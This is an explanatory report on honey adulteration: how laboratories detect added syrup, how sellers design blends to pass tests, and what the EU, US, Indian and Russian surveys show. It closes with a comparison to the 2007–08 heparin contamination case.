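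Honey naturally contains enzymes that bees add to nectar, so a laboratory has to look for types that bees don't produce. Walker and colleagues reviewed certificates for three British supermarket honeys in which a laboratory had found a foreign enzyme that breaks down starch. The certificates didn't list the enzyme's concentration, and little research on this test has been published. The same honeys tested negative for four other kinds of foreign enzyme.

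Some sellers add enzymes to honey. Food standards require a minimum activity of diastase, an enzyme in honey that breaks down starch and is destroyed by heat. The *Joint Statement on Honey Adulteration* (2025), from the beekeeping and farming organisations Apimondia, BeeLife, EPBA and COPA-COGECA, lists enzymes among the foreign substances that sellers add.

The leftover starch fragments are chains of glucose units. Elflein and Raezke had already checked for the shorter ones, called oligosaccharides. Ždiniaková and colleagues treated chains of six or more units as suspicious. The joint statement says that one such method can detect corn syrup from about 1 per cent. But such tests miss beet and cane syrups, which don't come from starch, and a well-purified starch syrup contains fewer fragments to detect. The European Commission now reports signs that genuine honey contains some of these chains.

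### Single markers

Other tests look for one substance that syrup contains and honey normally doesn't. The Commission describes these, among others:

| Marker | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AFGP (2-acetylfuran-3-glucopyranoside) | Rice syrup; nobody has yet found it in genuine honey | Says nothing about other syrups |
| Mannose | Starch-based syrups, and honey treated with resins | Some honeys, such as jujube and eucalyptus, may contain it naturally |
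| Difructose anhydride III | Two fructose molecules that join when sugar is heated | Can form in other heated sugary foods |
| Psicose, a rare sugar | 69 per cent of the syrups in one study | Absent from the other 31 per cent, and present in a few plants |
| 3-Methoxytyramine, a pigment | Beet syrup | Says nothing about other syrups |
| Ectoine | Enzyme preparations used to make fructose | Also present in some bee feeds |

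None of these substances makes syrup sweet, so a manufacturer can remove the marker and still sell the syrup. The four organisations say that once a scientific paper describes a new marker, fraudsters quickly develop ways to remove it. They don't name a marker that disappeared or say how long it took, so this is the opinion of people who know the trade, not a measured result.

They suggest testing for more markers at once, or keeping a marker's identity secret except in audits and court cases. But secrecy can prevent others from checking a result. The laboratory reported "some syrup markers" in all three supermarket honeys without naming the markers, so Walker and colleagues could not check the finding. An honest packer accused on that basis would have the same difficulty.

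Keeping secret what a laboratory measures also protects less than it seems to. A seller who can pay for analyses can send in several blends and keep the one that passes.

### Pollen, fine filters and resins

Pollen is mostly evidence of where honey came from. An analyst identifies the grains under a microscope and works out which flowers, and so which region, produced the honey. Fine filtration hides the origin by removing the grains, and adding pollen from another region can make the honey appear to come from there.

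Syrup also lowers the number of pollen grains per gram, but the count varies so much between honeys that a low count is weak evidence of added syrup. India's food regulator proposed a minimum of 50,000 grains per gram in 2017, adopted 25,000 in 2018 and cut it to 5,000 in 2020, according to Down To Earth's *The Honey Trap*. A former head of the National Bee Board said the cut had legalised adulteration. The Central Bee Research and Training Institute said studies in India and abroad supported the 5,000 minimum. The magazine was suspicious of the change but accepted that a higher minimum might not help, since sellers can add pollen.

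In resin treatment, honey flows past synthetic beads that remove dissolved substances such as antibiotics, pesticides, colour and hydroxymethylfurfural (HMF), a compound that forms when honey is heated. According to *Physicochemical Composition of Local and Imported Honeys Associated with Quality Standards*, the treatment also removes flavour, aroma and pollen. A 2018 European Parliament resolution, quoted in Down To Earth, says that when the antibiotic chloramphenicol was found in their honey in 2002, Chinese exporters responded by using resin filters instead of complying with the rules.

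Treated honey has little character left, which makes it easy to blend. Industry gossip in India claims that "resin technology" also gets syrup past laboratory tests, but Down To Earth could not find out whether it does. Laboratories can test for the treatment itself by looking for mannose, which it can leave in the honey.

### NMR profiles

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) lets a laboratory examine many substances in one measurement. The nuclei of hydrogen atoms behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, they respond to radio waves at frequencies that depend slightly on the neighbouring atoms, so each compound produces its own set of peaks. The size of the peaks shows how much of the compound is present.

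A laboratory can use the result as a targeted test for a substance such as mannose, or as a fingerprint test. The largest database belongs to the instrument maker Bruker and, according to the joint statement, holds more than 28,500 samples from over 50 countries.

NMR became widely known in Australia in 2018, when honeys that could pass the official C4 test failed NMR testing. Beckett (2018) describes the dispute over these results in *What is fake honey and why didn't the official tests pick it*. Capilano, the country's largest honey producer, replied that NMR was unreliable. Walker and colleagues report some support for this view from a government review, which raised the concern that laboratories had set the "typical" ranges using honeys mainly from Europe and Asia.

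NMR can give a different result from other methods even on a simple measurement. For one of the supermarket honeys, NMR measured 51 milligrams of HMF per kilogram and liquid chromatography measured 37. The legal maximum is 40, so only the NMR result put the honey over the limit.

Some syrups now get past NMR too. The *Statement on our current recommendation for honey authenticity testing* (March 2026) from Eurofins, a large commercial laboratory group, says that "honey-tailored" syrups "can sometimes evade NMR alone". For honey from high-risk countries, it recommends using five kinds of test together: isotope analysis, NMR, high-resolution mass spectrometry, protein analysis and pollen analysis.

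Eurofins sells all five, and its statement includes order codes but no figures, and doesn't identify a syrup or a case. Still, Eurofins has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so the claim that NMR can miss tailored syrup seems more reliable than the claim that the full set of five is "future-proof", for which the statement provides no evidence.

### High-resolution mass spectrometry and DNA

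High-resolution mass spectrometry measures mass precisely enough that chemists can usually work out a compound's chemical formula. The formula doesn't always identify the compound, because glucose, fructose, mannose and psicose all have the same formula and the same mass. The laboratory has to separate them on a column first. Ždiniaková and colleagues also confirmed mannose by NMR before counting it.

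The method detects much smaller traces than NMR does. It also records everything the instrument detected, so when chemists discover a new marker, they can search for it in the records of honey they tested years ago. A seller whose honey passes every test on the day of sale can still be exposed later, a risk that the older tests for a single substance don't carry.

Syrup also contains traces of DNA from its source plant. A laboratory can copy a stretch of DNA found only in rice or maize until there is enough to measure, and the Commission cites methods that detect syrup from these plants at 1 per cent. A second kind of DNA test, the fingerprint test, sequences the genetic material from pollen, bees and the microbes in bees' guts.

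Laboratories in Latvia and Austria sell the second kind and have reported very high rates of adulteration. Critics object that their database is small and that nobody has validated the method. Germany's food safety office advises against using it alone. According to the four organisations, DNA methods have not yet been through a ring trial, in which many laboratories test the same samples. Fine filtration is also a problem because it removes the pollen that carries much of the DNA.

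### Sellers who check their blends first

The best evidence that sellers design their mixtures to pass the tests comes from the European Union's anti-fraud office, OLAF. After the border tests of 2021 and 2022, OLAF and national authorities inspected sites, took samples, and searched computers and phone records. They found that exporters and importers were working together and regularly used accredited laboratories to adjust their mixtures of honey and sugar, so that neither customers nor officials would detect the syrup when the honey was imported.

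This finding, from the traders' own records, is direct evidence of intent, but it concerns the blend. The traders could have varied the amount of an ordinary syrup until the mixture passed, so it doesn't establish that anyone had altered the syrup itself.

In 2020 Down To Earth found manufacturers advertising syrups on Chinese trading sites, including Alibaba, with claims that they could pass tests for C3 and C4 sugars, starch fragments and two rice markers, and in some cases NMR. One product was called "Fructose Rice Syrup for Honey". These companies had sent India more than 11,000 tonnes of fructose syrup in four years, about 70 per cent of what it imported from China. That total covers all uses of the syrup, not only honey.

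### The Indian investigation

Advertisements may be false, so the magazine and the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and campaigning group in New Delhi, tried the syrups themselves. Their staff posed as honey traders and asked two Chinese companies for 200 tonnes of syrup that would pass India's tests. Both agreed. One said most of its customers mixed 50 to 80 per cent syrup into their honey, and it sent samples through Hong Kong labelled as pigment.

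The investigators also visited a factory in Jaspur, in the northern state of Uttarakhand, that made rice syrups. The owner gave them a sample of what the trade calls "all pass" syrup and said he would bill a full order as honey. He told them the syrup would pass every test except NMR.

The Centre's scientists then mixed the syrups into raw honey from a beekeeper and into a branded honey that had passed the Indian tests. They sent the mixtures to a National Dairy Development Board laboratory in Gujarat, with unmixed raw honey as a control.

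| Share of syrup | Syrup used | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Chinese, Indian | C4 sugar, C3 sugar, starch fragments | Pass |
| 50% | Chinese, Indian | C4 sugar, C3 sugar, starch fragments | Pass |
| 75% | Chinese | C4 sugar, C3 sugar, starch fragments | Fail |
| 25% and 50% (second round) | Indian | Rice marker AFGP | Pass |

The failure at 75 per cent shows that the laboratory could detect this kind of adulteration when there was enough of it, and it contradicts the upper end of the supplier's claim.

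India's regulator, the Food Safety and Standards Authority of India (FSSAI), replied the next day in a press release. FSSAI (2020) asked why the Centre had not tested the mixtures for AFGP, a test India required. It defended dropping a second rice marker, saying AFGP was more sensitive. It also rejected compulsory NMR because the equipment was expensive and no database of Indian honey existed.

The objection about AFGP was fair, since the first round had left out one of the official tests. The two sides met on 4 December. According to Down To Earth's *Urges food regulator to take quick action against nefarious business*, officials said that the isotope and starch tests could not detect rice syrup and that the AFGP test was needed. The Centre had two more mixtures tested, with 25 and 50 per cent Jaspur syrup, and gave the regulator the results on 17 December. According to Centre for Science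 and Environment slides, both passed. This answers the objection for the Indian syrup, but not for the Chinese one.

NutraIngredients-Asia reported in *Sticky situation* (2021) that the regulator had begun a nationwide investigation. The regulator also commissioned a study and asked customs to make importers declare what they would use syrup for. But the Centre for Science and Environment complained in *FSSAI has not taken strong, decisive and public action on honey adulteration* (2021) that the regulator never told the public such syrups existed.

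The Centre also tested honey from shops, and these results got most of the attention. Seven of eight large brands passed the Indian tests. A German laboratory tested 22 samples from 13 brands using NMR and the second rice marker, and the Centre counted 17 failures. These results are weaker evidence than those from the mixtures, because nobody knew what was in the jars. They also depend on whether the German database covered Indian honey well enough, which the Centre said it did and the regulator doubted. One small brand failed the C4 test but passed NMR, so NMR does not simply replace the C4 test.

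The experiment tested only a handful of mixtures in one laboratory. It showed that a honey could be half syrup and still pass the official tests, but not how often this happens.

### Design, or just the cheapest untested syrup?

Sellers may have moved to whichever cheap syrup the laboratories weren't yet testing for, which would explain much of this history more simply than syrups designed to pass the tests. Beet and rice syrups are ordinary foods that happen to pass the standard isotope test. Cassava syrup will pass a test for a rice marker without special treatment, and one of the advertised products was a "tapioca fructose syrup".

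The European border samples fit this explanation quite well. Of the 147 suspicious consignments, 44 per cent contained two to five different markers, so the syrup makers had not cleaned those syrups very carefully. Most border laboratories were not looking for these markers, so a seller had no reason to pay for a cleaner syrup.

The Jaspur syrup is harder to explain this way. The factory worked with rice, yet honey that was half syrup passed the rice marker test. Either someone had removed the marker or prevented it from forming, or the syrup was made from something else. The Centre did not publish an analysis of the syrup alone. A useful test would compare the expensive "all pass" syrup with an ordinary rice syrup from the same factory across a range of markers. If the "all pass" syrup lacked traces that the ordinary one had, the case that it was designed to pass the tests would be much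 stronger.

Prices are weak evidence that the syrup was designed to pass tests. The Chinese companies quoted $710 to $950 a tonne, delivered to India. Rice syrup in Europe cost €0.40 to €0.60 a kilogram at about that time, or very roughly $470 to $710 a tonne. Buyers may have been paying extra for syrup that passes, although freight and differences between the markets could explain the gap.

At the prices beekeepers reported, using syrup instead of honey saved almost nothing, which complicates the Centre's own account. Beekeepers said they were getting only 60 to 70 rupees a kilogram for honey, while syrup cost around 60. The Centre had compared the price of syrup with the 120 rupees that beekeepers need to cover their costs. Perhaps syrup had already pushed the price of honey down to about the same level, as the beekeepers believed. Large buyers could also expect a discount on syrup, which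 would increase the saving. In Europe the incentive was clear, because imported honey cost more than €2 a kilogram.

Simple substitution is enough to explain the move from maize and cane to rice, wheat and beet, but it can't explain why traders had their blends tested before shipping them or why suppliers listed the tests their syrup would pass. The evidence that manufacturers remove individual markers is weaker and comes mainly from their advertising, the Jaspur samples and statements by beekeeping organisations.

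### Named substances or the whole pattern?

The four organisations consider profile methods "much more difficult to circumvent" than tests for single markers. A manufacturer trying to pass a profile test has to bring dozens of measurements into the normal range together, rather than deal with one substance, and changing one measurement may disturb another.

Sellers can get round this without any chemistry in two ways. They can add less syrup, and the Commission says fraudsters already adjust the amount to what laboratories can detect. They can also blend honeys from several places. Schoder's review *Honey Fraud as a Moving Analytical Target* (2026) points out that blending averages out unusual features and brings a poor honey closer to the middle of the database. The blend may contain only honey, in which case only the label is fraudulent.

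Profiles are also harder to defend in a dispute. A second laboratory can confirm a finding of AFGP, but a laboratory that finds an unusual pattern has to justify its database and statistics. Schoder adds that models based on a related technique that uses light instead of magnetism become much less accurate when other laboratories apply them to samples unlike those they were built on.

Running many targeted tests is a compromise, but the errors add up. Ždiniaková and colleagues flagged a honey if it failed any one of six checks. Suppose that each check wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine honeys, independently of the others. The share that fails at least one is then

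1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9 per cent

If each check wrongly fails 1 per cent of pure honeys, and the errors are independent, a set of 20 checks would wrongly fail 18 per cent. A laboratory can require two failures instead of one before it rejects a honey, but then a seller's adulterated honey can fail one check and still be accepted.

A sensible approach would be to use profiles to pick out suspicious consignments, then use named markers, documents and site visits to prove the case. The European investigators worked in roughly this way. Their accreditation did not cover their laboratory methods, and they learned what the traders had intended from phones and computers.

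### Blends optimised by AI

Schoder sorts the newer forms of fraud by the strength of the evidence. Falsified certificates and traceability records have the strongest support because authorities have found them in actual cases. Isotope and spectral tests have been shown to be vulnerable to imitation, since adulterated and genuine honey can give overlapping results, but this doesn't prove that the practice is widespread. Enzymes could chemically alter a syrup's sugars to resemble honey's, but this hasn't been confirmed as a separate form of fraud.

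An AI algorithm could choose the mixture of honey and syrups that deviates least from genuine honey on many measurements at once. Profiles are hard to beat because this is difficult to do by hand. Schoder calls AI-optimised blends "technically feasible but not enforcement-documented" in honey. Even the feasibility is partly an inference, because the honey studies in the review trained models to detect syrup or identify a honey's origin, and none tried to produce a blend that passes.

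The inference is reasonable, since a model that predicts whether a honey will pass can also rank possible blends. But the seller can't see the laboratory's database or statistics, so he would still need real test results to correct the model. The traders in the OLAF case already got such results from accredited laboratories, and they managed without AI.

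## How much honey is adulterated, and can the surveys tell?

In the winter of 2021–22, a European survey flagged 46 per cent of imported honey consignments as suspicious. An American survey that began a few months later found undeclared sweeteners in 3 per cent of its samples. The American test can't detect rice or beet syrup, while the European laboratory ran six checks and flagged any honey that failed at least one. Differences between the tests may therefore explain much of the gap.

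### The main surveys

The European Union ran an earlier survey in 2015. Inspectors collected honey at different stages of the food chain between 1 June and 15 July, according to the European Commission's *Coordinated control plan to establish the prevalence of fraudulent practices* (2015). They took 2,264 samples across the EU, Norway and Switzerland. Laboratories began with simpler checks, such as taste, pollen, enzyme activity and sugar profile. Only samples that passed went on to isotope tests for added syrup, according to the European Commission's *Frequency of honey adulteration*.

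The 14 per cent usually quoted from this survey covers only the isotope stage, where 127 of 893 samples were suspicious, according to Maquet (2018). It leaves out honeys that had already failed a simpler check. Walker and colleagues write that about 20 per cent of the survey's 2,264 samples showed signs of foreign sugars, while the Government Chemist's *GC team contributes to ongoing discussions on honey authenticity* reports that 38 per cent failed authenticity criteria. The survey also looked for honey labelled with the wrong flower or country, which may explain much of the 38 per cent.

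Honey from a single EU country was suspicious more often than blends of EU and non-EU honey (19 per cent compared with 9 per cent). Blending can hide added syrup, but it can also prevent false positives for genuine honey, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that European producers cheat more.

The survey of 2021–22 looked only at imports. Authorities in 15 member states, Norway and Switzerland sampled 320 consignments from 20 countries, mostly at border posts. The sample was random and covered about 15 per cent of the consignments presented for import control in that period. Ždiniaková and colleagues flagged 147 of the 320 as suspicious. The markers that flagged honey most often were starch fragments and mannose. The older isotope test for maize and cane sugar was "not effective". The suspicious consignments included 66 of 89 from China, 14 of 15 from Turkey and all 10 from the United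 Kingdom, although the British honey had probably come from other countries.

Imported honey cost an average of €2.32 a kilogram in 2021, and rice syrup cost €0.40 to €0.60. A trader who replaced 30 per cent of a 20-tonne load of honey with syrup at €0.50 a kilogram would save about €10,900, nearly a quarter of the load's cost.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *FY22/23 Sample Collection and Analysis of Imported Honey for Economically Motivated Adulteration* reports violations in 3 of 107 samples, compared with 14 of 144 in the previous survey. Its *FY25 Sample Collection and Analysis of Domestically Produced and Imported Honey* reports violations in 4 of 102. The agency says its isotope test detects only "a subset of undeclared sweeteners".

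| Survey | Honey sampled | Tests for syrup | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2015–17 | 893 samples that had passed simpler checks | Isotope tests for C4 and C3 sugars | 127 (14%) |
| EU, 2021–22 | 320 import consignments | Isotope tests, starch fragments and three other markers | 147 (46%) |
| US, 2021–22 | 144 imports | Isotope test | 14 (10%) |
| US, 2022–23 | 107 imports | Isotope test | 3 (3%) |
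| US, 2025 | 54 domestic honeys and 48 imports | Isotope test | 4 (4%) |

Chance can't explain the gap between 3 and 46 per cent. Given the sample sizes, the underlying failure rates were probably about 1 to 8 per cent for the American survey and 40 to 52 per cent for the European one. The honey also differed in origin, with only one of the 107 samples in the American survey coming from China, compared with 89 of the 320 in the European one. But if European officials had used only the American kind of test, most of their 147 suspicious consignments would probably have passed.

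The rise from 14 to 46 per cent in Europe is also poor evidence that fraud grew. Ždiniaková and colleagues point out that better detection may explain the rise, and they warn against generalising their results to other situations.

A falling rate can also be misleading. RIA Novosti (2026), quoting the state quality body Roskachestvo, reported in November that adulteration with glucose and maltose syrups in Russia had fallen from 75 per cent in 2024 to 19 per cent in 2026. The report gives no sample size or test method, and does not make clear whether these are shares of all honey or only of adulterated honey. The figure would also have fallen if sellers had switched to another kind of syrup. From 1 December 2026 Russia has a standard method for detecting maize and cane sugar, the kinds that the European laboratory could no longer find.

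### From flagged samples to adulterated honey

Let p be the share of samples that really are adulterated, D the share of those that the tests detect, and F the false positive rate. Then

share flagged = p × D + (1 − p) × F

A survey measures only the left-hand side. The values of D and F below are invented, to show how much they matter.

| Share flagged | Detected (D) | False positives (F) | Really adulterated (p) |
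|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (EU, 2021–22) | 100% | 0% | 46% |
| 46% | 70% | 5% | 63% |
| 46% | 90% | 29% | 28% |
| 3% (US, 2022–23) | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 3% | 10% | 0% | 28% |

The European and American results could therefore both come from markets in which 28 per cent of honey was adulterated. The European figure could be too high or too low, while the American one is more likely to be too low because the test misses whole classes of syrup.

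To estimate F, a laboratory would need known-pure honey from the countries that supply Europe. It would also need to mix some of that honey with the syrups that sellers currently use, to estimate D. Including both kinds of sample, unmarked, in a survey would measure both rates under the survey's own conditions.

Even if every test result were correct, the survey would not show how much of the EU's honey is adulterated. The European laboratory could tell whether a marker was present but not how much syrup the honey contained, so a consignment with 2 per cent syrup counted the same as one with 50 per cent. The survey also covered only imports, and it counted consignments rather than tonnes. The EU produced about 282,000 tonnes of honey in 2024 and imported 175,000, according to a letter from the European Beekeeping Association (2026). If 46 per cent of the imported tonnage had been adulterated,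 that would have been less than 18 per cent of production and imports combined.

### How genuine honey can be flagged

Only 44 per cent of the consignments the laboratory flagged as suspicious contained more than one marker. If it had required two, it would have flagged about 65 of the 320, or 20 per cent, which is less than half the headline rate.

The European Commission now calls starch fragments "only an indicator", because genuine honey may contain them too. British experts say that chains of six to 20 sugar units occur in some honeys, mainly honeydew honey, which bees make from the secretions of plants or of insects that feed on them. Ždiniaková and colleagues don't report how many consignments they flagged for starch fragments alone, so readers can't work out what the rate would be without this marker.

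The isotope limits may also cause false positives. In the Chinese study, about 70 per cent of genuine honeys exceeded one of them. The European laboratory raised that limit from 2.1‰ to between 2.5 and 2.7‰, depending on the pair of readings, to allow for measurement error. This would clear some genuine honeys, but any with natural differences above the raised limit would still fail.

British importers explain the Chinese results differently. Beekeepers in China and other humid countries often harvest honey early and dry it by machine, and the importers argue that this creates misleading markers, the chemist Michael Walker told Food Manufacture. One theory is that yeast grows in the wet honey and releases mannose as its cells break down.

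Nobody has demonstrated this by experiment, according to the Government Chemist's *Framework for interrogation of honey authenticity databases* (2025). It describes a study of acacia honey on sale in Italy, in which all 15 Chinese samples contained mannose and none of the European ones did. Another Chinese honey, from an authenticated source, also had none. That counts slightly against the importers' explanation, but it is only one sample, and it may not have been harvested early. Researchers could test the explanation by harvesting honey from the same hives early and late, drying the early batch and measuring mannose in both.

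Even if the importers are right, a consignment of machine-dried honey could contain no syrup and still not count as honey. The international definition requires bees to leave honey in the comb to ripen, and many people in the trade think machine-dried honey breaks this rule.

Laboratories also disagree with each other. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which beekeepers sent 14 honeys to two laboratories. Using high-resolution mass spectrometry, both laboratories suspected the same four honeys, but they disagreed about four others. No honey failed all three of the study's techniques at both laboratories.

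### The claims from DNA tests

The highest rates come from DNA sequencing. Heuvel (2026) reports in *Süßer Betrug* that German and European associations of professional beekeepers sent honey from German supermarkets for a newly developed DNA analysis, which classed 80 per cent of the samples as "not authentic". AGES's *Überprüfung der Authentizität von Honig*, an official Austrian survey, found adulteration in 3 of 52 honeys, or 6 per cent. Such a wide gap needs an explanation. The Austrian survey may have missed some syrup, and the two countries may not sell the same honey.

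Like any fingerprint test, the DNA test depends on its database of genuine honeys. One published study, *Honey bulk DNA metagenomic analysis to identify honey biological composition* (2025), covered 266 Estonian honeys and 103 from abroad. A database with that balance would contain few honeys like the blends sold in German supermarkets. A pure but finely filtered honey could also look unusual, because filtering removes much of the DNA.

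Germany's reference centre for food authenticity, part of the Max Rubner-Institut, could not check the published rates. In June 2025 it said it had no access to the documents behind the results reported in the media (Max Rubner-Institut, *Projects of the NRZ-Authent concerning Honey Authenticity Control*, 2025). The federal food safety office had already advised against relying on sequencing alone.

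The centre has since compared sequencing with infrared light, mass spectrometry and NMR. It reported in July 2026 that sequencing did not seem suitable for clearly proving that someone had added syrup, while the other three techniques showed good to high potential, especially in combination (Max Rubner-Institut, *Bericht vom 7. NRZ-Authent Fachgespräch Authentizität von Honig*, 2026). This is the strongest objection to the 80 per cent figure, because it concerns what the method can detect and not only whether the paperwork is complete, but the published summary gives no error rates. Pellegrin, Linsinger and Alvarellos (2026), of the EU's Joint Research Centre, consider sequencing promising but want rigorous testing, trials across several laboratories and comparison with existing methods.

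Beekeepers disagree about DNA testing. The professional association DBIB (2025) wants official laboratories to add DNA tests now, arguing that forgers can defeat any single method. Austrian beekeepers have urged retailers to adopt the tests without waiting for the EU to act, according to Landwirtschaftskammer Österreich's *Biene Österreich*. Deutscher Imkerbund (2025), the larger German association, is more cautious. It says that the method lacks international recognition for judging authenticity and that a legally binding version will take some time.

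### Why suspicious honey still enters the market

Many beekeepers and campaigners treat the 46 per cent as a measured rate of fraud. DBIB calls it a "falsification rate". The European farming organisations Copa and Cogeca responded with a statement about "finally putting a figure on foul play", which Bee Culture's *The EU market is flooded with syrup-based "honey"* (2023) reprinted. Retailers and industry bodies point to their own checks and existing controls. The Government Chemist's *Understanding honey fraud and the role of authenticity testing* (2026), which summarises a press article on the dispute, says the extent of the fraud remains unclear.

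The European Commission accepts that some imported honey is adulterated, but it rejected a ban on imports from the countries concerned. It said that good operators "should not pay for the bad ones" and that about half of the honey had appeared unadulterated.

Border officials often can't refuse a consignment that the new tests flag. According to the European Beekeeping Association, EU law requires them to use methods prescribed in the law or fully validated methods that a court would accept. The EU has not adopted such methods for detecting syrup in honey. Because the laboratory's accreditation didn't cover its methods in 2021–22, a country that wanted to prosecute might have had to retest the honey. National authorities mostly retested with official techniques that the Commission describes as less effective against sophisticated adulteration. The Commission concluded that some of the suspicious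 honey remained on the market undetected.

By March 2023 authorities had investigated 44 operators. The Commission gives the number sanctioned as seven in one place and nine in another. Authorities had also rejected, recalled or downgraded 340 tonnes of honey, about 0.2 per cent of the EU's annual imports. Officials often lacked a test that could confirm the other flags, so those flags may still have been correct.

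The US FDA refused entry to every imported shipment that failed its isotope test in the 2021–23 surveys. The European tests were broader, but failing them was not enough by itself to stop a shipment. Under either system, a seller who uses the right syrup faces a low expected penalty.

In May 2025 Germany's state ministers agreed unanimously that food inspectors may use private laboratories' modern methods even if these are not on the official federal list (ernährung aktuell, 2025). They also asked the national reference centre to assess those methods. The agreement makes it easier to investigate a honey, but a prosecutor would still have to defend the test result in court.

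### HarmHoney

The Joint Research Centre leads HarmHoney, a project to harmonise modern methods for detecting adulterated honey so that official laboratories can run the same tests and get the same result. The Deutscher Imkerbund, which supplies the project with honey samples, says in *Information des Deutschen Imkerbundes zu DNA* that the project's results will belong to the European public rather than to one private laboratory.

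Before officials can rely on a method, many laboratories have to test the same samples to find out how closely their results agree. The European Beekeeping Association says this takes at least eight laboratories and ideally more than 30. Standards bodies then have to adopt the method, the Commission has to write it into EU law, and laboratories have to train their staff.

The beekeepers' association expects the later stages to take at least two to three years after the trial between laboratories. By that estimate, binding methods would arrive in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, even if the trial had finished when the association wrote in March 2026. The estimate is unofficial and comes from a group that is pressing the Commission to move faster. The association also complains that the EU has no official reference laboratory for honey, although the law has allowed for one since 2018.

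The new methods may be out of date by the time they become binding. Sellers will be able to read the published standard, and syrup makers can change their recipes faster than the EU can amend the law. The Commission could reduce this problem by writing the rules for validating tests into law and letting scientists update the list of markers.

### Judging a database and weighing a marker

Britain's framework starts from a problem with fingerprint tests. Private companies own the largest collections of honey profiles, so a packer accused of fraud often can't find out which honeys the laboratory used for comparison. At a seminar in 2019, two database owners offered to open their collections to regulators, but only in disputes over formal enforcement.

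The Government Chemist and the environment ministry commissioned a group of honey laboratories, public analysts, statisticians and a judge to write questions for the owners of honey databases. An investigator would ask what the database is for, how its owner knew that each honey was genuine, and whether the samples cover the kind of honey in dispute. The investigator would also ask whether the laboratory compared a manuka honey with all honeys or only with other manukas. The framework is not government policy, and it lists owners' reluctance to allow inspection among the obstacles.

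It also proposes a way to state how strong a finding is. The analyst divides the probability of the finding if the honey is adulterated by its probability if the honey is genuine. A ratio of 10 means the finding is ten times more likely with adulterated honey than with genuine honey. It doesn't mean the honey is ten times more likely to be adulterated than genuine, because that also depends on how common adulteration is.

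The framework cites two sets of genuine Chinese honeys, one of 160 and one of 106, in which researchers found no AFGP, the rice syrup marker. It cautiously assumes that one more genuine honey would have contained it. For mannose, it shows how the evidence would change if every honey in which researchers found the marker were genuine. In every case it assumes that 95 per cent of adulterated honeys contain the marker. The last column below also assumes, for illustration, that a fifth of all honey is adulterated.

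| Marker | Share of genuine honeys containing it | Strength of evidence | Chance that a flagged honey is adulterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFGP, both sets combined | 0.37% | 256 | 98% |
| AFGP, smaller set only | 0.9% | 105 | 96% |
| Mannose, if rare in genuine honey | 1% | 95 | 96% |
| Mannose, using a survey of 5,300 honeys | 8% | 12 | 75% |
| Mannose, using the Italian study | 25% | 4 | 50% |

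The figure of 95 per cent is too high for AFGP, since beet syrup contains none and some rice syrups contain very little. If only a tenth of adulterated honeys contained it, the strength of evidence would fall from 256 to 27. The chance that a flagged honey was adulterated would still be about 87 per cent. But a honey without AFGP could easily contain a syrup that lacks it.

Under the framework, analysts can multiply the strengths of independent findings, but two instruments that both detect mannose count as one finding. A laboratory that alleges adulteration must also report how strong its evidence is. British prosecutors have to prove food fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but a public accusation can do damage even without a trial. After NMR results reached the media in Australia, honey sales reportedly fell by 15 to 30 per cent.

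The same approach would make surveys more useful. On the least favourable figures for mannose, a border consignment flagged only for mannose would be as likely to be genuine as adulterated, while one containing AFGP would very probably be adulterated. The 46 per cent figure includes both kinds of consignment as equally suspicious.

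## Why are some quality tests easier to beat than others?

Milk buyers care about nitrogen only as a sign of protein, and honey buyers care about carbon isotopes only as a sign that the honey is pure. Companies that bought heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, measured how well it delayed clotting, which was much closer to what they wanted. In 2007 an adulterated version was passing that test and harming patients.

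### Heparin

Heparin, which manufacturers extract from pig intestines, is a mixture of sugar chains that differ in length and in where sulfate groups attach, so chemists had no simple definition of pure heparin. The official American standard, set by USP, relied on a clotting test for potency. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, this approach was based on the assumption that a contaminated batch would be weaker and fail. Laboratories also checked for stray proteins, fats and DNA, but not for foreign sugar chains (HospiMedica's *Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate Bioassay Developed to Protect Heparin Supplies* (2008)).

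The adulterant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a sugar chain. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate comes from animal cartilage. Adding more sulfate groups turns it into a compound that does not occur in nature and that "mimics heparin's activities", as the FDA's Janet Woodcock put it in BioPharm International. OSCS cost nearly 100 times less to produce than heparin, according to Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012).

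In November 2007, American dialysis patients began to suffer sudden drops in blood pressure, nausea and shortness of breath, often within half an hour of a dose of heparin. The FDA heard about the reactions on 4 January 2008. Within days, officials suspected heparin from Baxter Healthcare, which supplied about half the American market, according to *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January and all its heparin vials on 29 February.

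The standard tests could not distinguish the harmful lots of heparin from the others. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team from the FDA, two American universities and the Ronzoni Institute in Milan used more detailed methods to identify the contaminant, OSCS. On the NMR frequency scale, OSCS has a peak at about 2.15, close to but separate from a heparin peak at 2.05. Capillary electrophoresis, which uses an electric field to separate molecules in a thin tube, also revealed the contaminant. The FDA named it on 17 March, ten weeks after the first report.

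Kishimoto and colleagues then investigated whether OSCS could cause the reactions, in *Contaminated heparin associated with adverse clinical events* (2008). They tested 29 lots without knowing which were suspect (The Hospitalist). All 13 lots linked to reactions contained OSCS, according to HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System*. In human plasma, contaminated heparin that was 19.3 per cent OSCS by weight activated an enzyme that can lead to the release of bradykinin, which acts on blood vessels. Infusions of OSCS lowered blood pressure in pigs.

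Records from dialysis centres and hospitals support this explanation. Of 130 reactions for which investigators had lot information, 98.5 per cent occurred at facilities that had contaminated heparin (NEJM Clinician). Investigators knew exactly which lot the patient had received in 54 cases, and the lot was contaminated in 52 of them.

The number of deaths is much less certain. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81, while *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* puts it above 100 in North America alone. The FDA examined 94 reports of deaths and judged heparin a "probable or likely" cause of three. Only 13 of the reports included a lot number, so the agency usually couldn't tell whether the patient had received contaminated heparin. Many of the patients were already very ill.

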